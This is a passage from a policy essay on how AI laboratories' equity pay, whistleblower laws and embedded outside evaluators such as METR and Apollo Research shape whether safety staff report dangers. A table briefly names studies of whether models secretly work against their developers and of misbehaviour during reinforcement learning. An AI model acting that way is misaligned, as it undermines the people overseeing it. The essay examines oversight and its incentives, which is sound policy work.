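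Much disagreement about risk falls outside SB 53. A tester has a strong claim to protection if she finds that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen and her company plans to release the model anyway. A tester who thinks that the tests were too easy, or that two more weeks of testing would have been wise, probably has a weak claim, because she can't point to a specific danger. David Robinson's complaint about OpenAI's trial-and-error culture would be even harder to fit into the law's definition. The law also doesn't protect statements to journalists or the public, or conversations with outside evaluators. One of the researchers OpenAI fired in October says that such conversations were the reason for the firing.

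New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires safety plans and incident reports but has no whistleblower protections, so staff there have to rely on the state's general labour law. That law is in some ways broader than SB 53, because it covers contractors and all current and former employees. They can report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to a supervisor or a public body, and a court can order the employer to reinstate them. But the law applies to workers in New York, and most laboratory staff work in California.

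Illinois's SB 315 may help more through auditors than through employees. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If laboratories choose and pay those auditors, the audits could have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's old pollution audits.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover employees and contractors nationwide. It would protect people who report that a company failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company broke no law. A whistleblower who won a case could get their job back and receive double their lost pay. If the bill does not pass before the next Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

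For AI researchers, whether lost pay includes shares may matter more than whether it is doubled. If the hypothetical researcher were fired after 30 months and won her job back a year later, she would have lost $460,000 in salary and bonus, plus another 12,000 shares, worth $1.8 million, that would have vested that year. A court that doubled her lost cash pay but left out the shares would award her $920,000, which is $1.34 million less than the $2.26 million she would have received in cash and shares if she had kept quiet.

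Anthropic's stock-market listing gave its staff some further protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders. A safety researcher who tells the Securities and Exchange Commission that her employer misled investors about a test can also receive 10% to 30% of the penalties if they exceed $1 million. Dyck and colleagues' finding about health-care fraud suggests such rewards work. However, a company can describe a test truthfully and still release a dangerous model.

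Legal protections are also usually weaker in practice than on paper. Richard Moberly's "Unfulfilled Expectations" (2007) found that government investigators decided for the employee in only 3.6% of whistleblower complaints during the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley. Some complaints were surely weak, and some employees settled. Even so, a researcher who knew that figure might reasonably decide not to risk several million dollars on the chance of winning.

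### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators can check a lab's models without owning its shares or fearing that it will fire them. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting such evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six evaluators equipment and a workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can make METR remove some sensitive information from its reports but cannot veto their conclusions.

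METR's first reports under this arrangement came out in November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to report that this evidence had been redacted and why, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

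In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The disagreement was mild, but it concerned a threshold the company had set for itself, and METR published it two weeks before Anthropic's listing. An employee with unvested shares would have had much more to lose by publishing it.

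Deeper access seems to make evaluators' reports harder to check. Earlier in 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, none of the redactions mattered to its conclusions, except where noted. In November, however, most of the best evidence was missing. Readers have to take more of METR's judgment on trust, so its independence matters more.

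OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each of its four evaluators has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
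| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can publish results only on released models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research for redactions and for delays before publication. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). These terms are better than those in the older contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external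 testing* (2025), which required evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything.

The terms on internal models are stricter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish results about it. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the public won't be told of even the most serious problem if it appears in that model. Transluce also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

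The rules on talking to staff matter most for safety researchers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, an outside evaluator, Apollo must tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with the employee. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages.

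OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that no standards exist yet for this kind of work. The company has a reasonable interest in checking rumours before an evaluator publishes them, but a researcher cannot report a problem discreetly if the evaluator must first tell her employer. She would then risk about as much by speaking to the evaluator as by going to her manager. An evaluator could reduce this risk by interviewing a random sample of safety staff every month, so that nobody could infer from a meeting that someone had complained.

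Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and says an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The staffing criticism looks fair, since METR lists 25 technical staff below its leadership and now has assessments under way at two laboratories. The point about authority is right too, although a company that dismissed METR after an unwelcome report would attract a lot of attention. Friendships are harder to regulate, because anyone who understands frontier models well enough to evaluate them probably knows people who build them.

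### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic says evaluators need to be independent and should neither hold equity in the company nor depend on it financially, but its own safety staff would meet neither condition.

METR meets this standard better than most. According to its About METR page, it has never accepted money from AI companies. Donations and a small contract with the European Union's AI Office fund it, and it can't accept gifts from employees of frontier laboratories. But much of its work depends on large amounts of free access to the companies' models. Transluce is also taking no payment for its OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

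Other evaluators accept payment from the laboratories. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. This rules out paying for a favorable result, but an evaluator that wants another contract next year still has a reason to please the laboratory. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a central fund, as in the Gujarat experiment, would remove that reason.

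Anthropic accepts that argument. In September it hired the consulting firm Accenture to test its models and safeguards. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a shared industry fund or from government, but is paying directly because neither kind of funding exists yet.

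The payments alone are unlikely to make Accenture dependent on Anthropic. Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's $1 billion over five years, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its annual revenue of around $70 billion. The business relationship is a bigger concern. Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, and it earns money by helping other companies adopt AI. A report that Claude was unsafe could cost Accenture far more than the evaluation contract pays.

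The prospect of being bought by a laboratory could also compromise an outside evaluator's independence. The Information reported, according to Mowshowitz, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but founders who think a customer might one day buy their company have a reason to stay on good terms with it, as does an individual evaluator who hopes for a job at a laboratory. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could help with individuals but would not prevent a takeover.

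Evaluators also have to compete with the laboratories for staff. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) advertised a research post at $285,548 to $503,116, and METR says it might pay exceptional researchers much more. METR also describes its base salaries as competitive with top AI laboratories, which seems right. The hypothetical researcher could earn slightly more there than her $460,000 in salary and bonus, but she would lose all of her unvested equity by moving.

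METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in an earlier fundraising appeal, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that hiring was METR's main constraint and that fundraising limited hiring, especially given the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. METR was then open to gifts from laboratory employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. It has since stopped accepting them.

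Refusing this money is expensive. Giving each of METR's 25 technical staff an extra $600,000 a year to match the hypothetical researcher's original equity would cost $15 million a year. Anthropic's employees own shares worth an estimated $232 billion, and 1% of those shares would cover that cost for about 150 years. Dario Amodei wrote in "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026) that all the company's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions. Much of this could go to AI safety, and charities that accept it will be able to hire people METR can't afford.

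Many grants to safety charities pass through pooled funds, so it is hard to tell how much the charities already depend on laboratory wealth. Some connections are indirect. For example, METR receives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. There is no sign that this has affected METR's reports. But a rule against gifts from employees doesn't cover investors, who may own more of the company than most employees.

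A charity that accepts wealth from AI labs can partly protect its independence by selling donated shares at once, so that its budget doesn't depend on their price. It can also ask for several years' funding in advance, which makes it harder for a donor to punish a critical report. Donors can help by giving to a fund that chooses recipients without consulting them. Even with these measures, the hope of future gifts could still influence the charity.

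### Changing what a dissenter can lose

A laboratory could also keep paying in shares but reduce the amount a dissenter would lose, most simply by shortening the vesting period. Suppose the hypothetical researcher received 12,000 units each year, vesting monthly within that year, instead of 48,000 over four years. If she were dismissed after 30 months, she would lose 6,000 unvested units worth $900,000 instead of 18,000 worth $2.7 million.

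But with shorter vesting, her managers would decide every year whether to give her another grant. She could lose $1.8 million a year at the current share price without being fired, and it would be harder to prove that her report was the reason. Shorter vesting therefore works best with the bank rule, under which a board committee controls her grants. Shorter vesting would also make her cheaper for rivals to hire. The studies of options suggest that more people would leave sooner, and some of them would be the critics the company most needs to hear from.

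Contracts could also protect the equity of safety researchers who raise concerns. If the company fired a researcher within, say, a year after she reported a serious safety problem, her shares would continue to vest unless an independent arbitrator found misconduct unrelated to the report. Start-ups already give some executives similar protection, with shares that vest early if a buyer takes over the company and fires them.

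In the earlier illustration, a researcher stayed silent because speaking had an expected cost of $1.4 million and she valued her report at only $1 million. With guaranteed equity, the expected cost falls to 25% of the $1.6 million in future pay she could lose, or $400,000, so she would speak. The guarantee would cost the company nothing unless it fired her.

Someone who expects to lose her job for poor work could abuse the guarantee by filing a weak report first. The contract could exclude reports made after a formal warning, but then managers could issue warnings early. A good arbitrator would catch many abuses on both sides, but she would need to see confidential test results, which laboratories dislike sharing. The guarantee also wouldn't protect the value of the shares if the report lowered their price. Other contract terms can also put shares at risk, as OpenAI's former exit agreements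 did even for vested shares.

Higher public pay would help people who want to leave for a government institute. Raising the pay of 100 technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute from £145,000, the most it advertised in 2025, to £500,000 would cost £35.5 million a year, a small sum for a government. The raise would be harder to justify politically, because each of them would earn nearly three times as much as the prime minister. The US Congress set a precedent in 1989 when it let several bank regulators leave the ordinary federal pay scale, partly to help them keep experienced examiners.

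Public institutes still couldn't match a large equity grant, and their staff might hope to join a laboratory later. That hope need not make an examiner lenient. "The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation" (2014), by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, tracked the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for private jobs when enforcement was strict. This fits the idea that banks hire regulators for their knowledge of tough rules better than the idea that banks reward leniency. But there are far fewer AI laboratories than banks, so an examiner who annoys one has fewer other possible employers.
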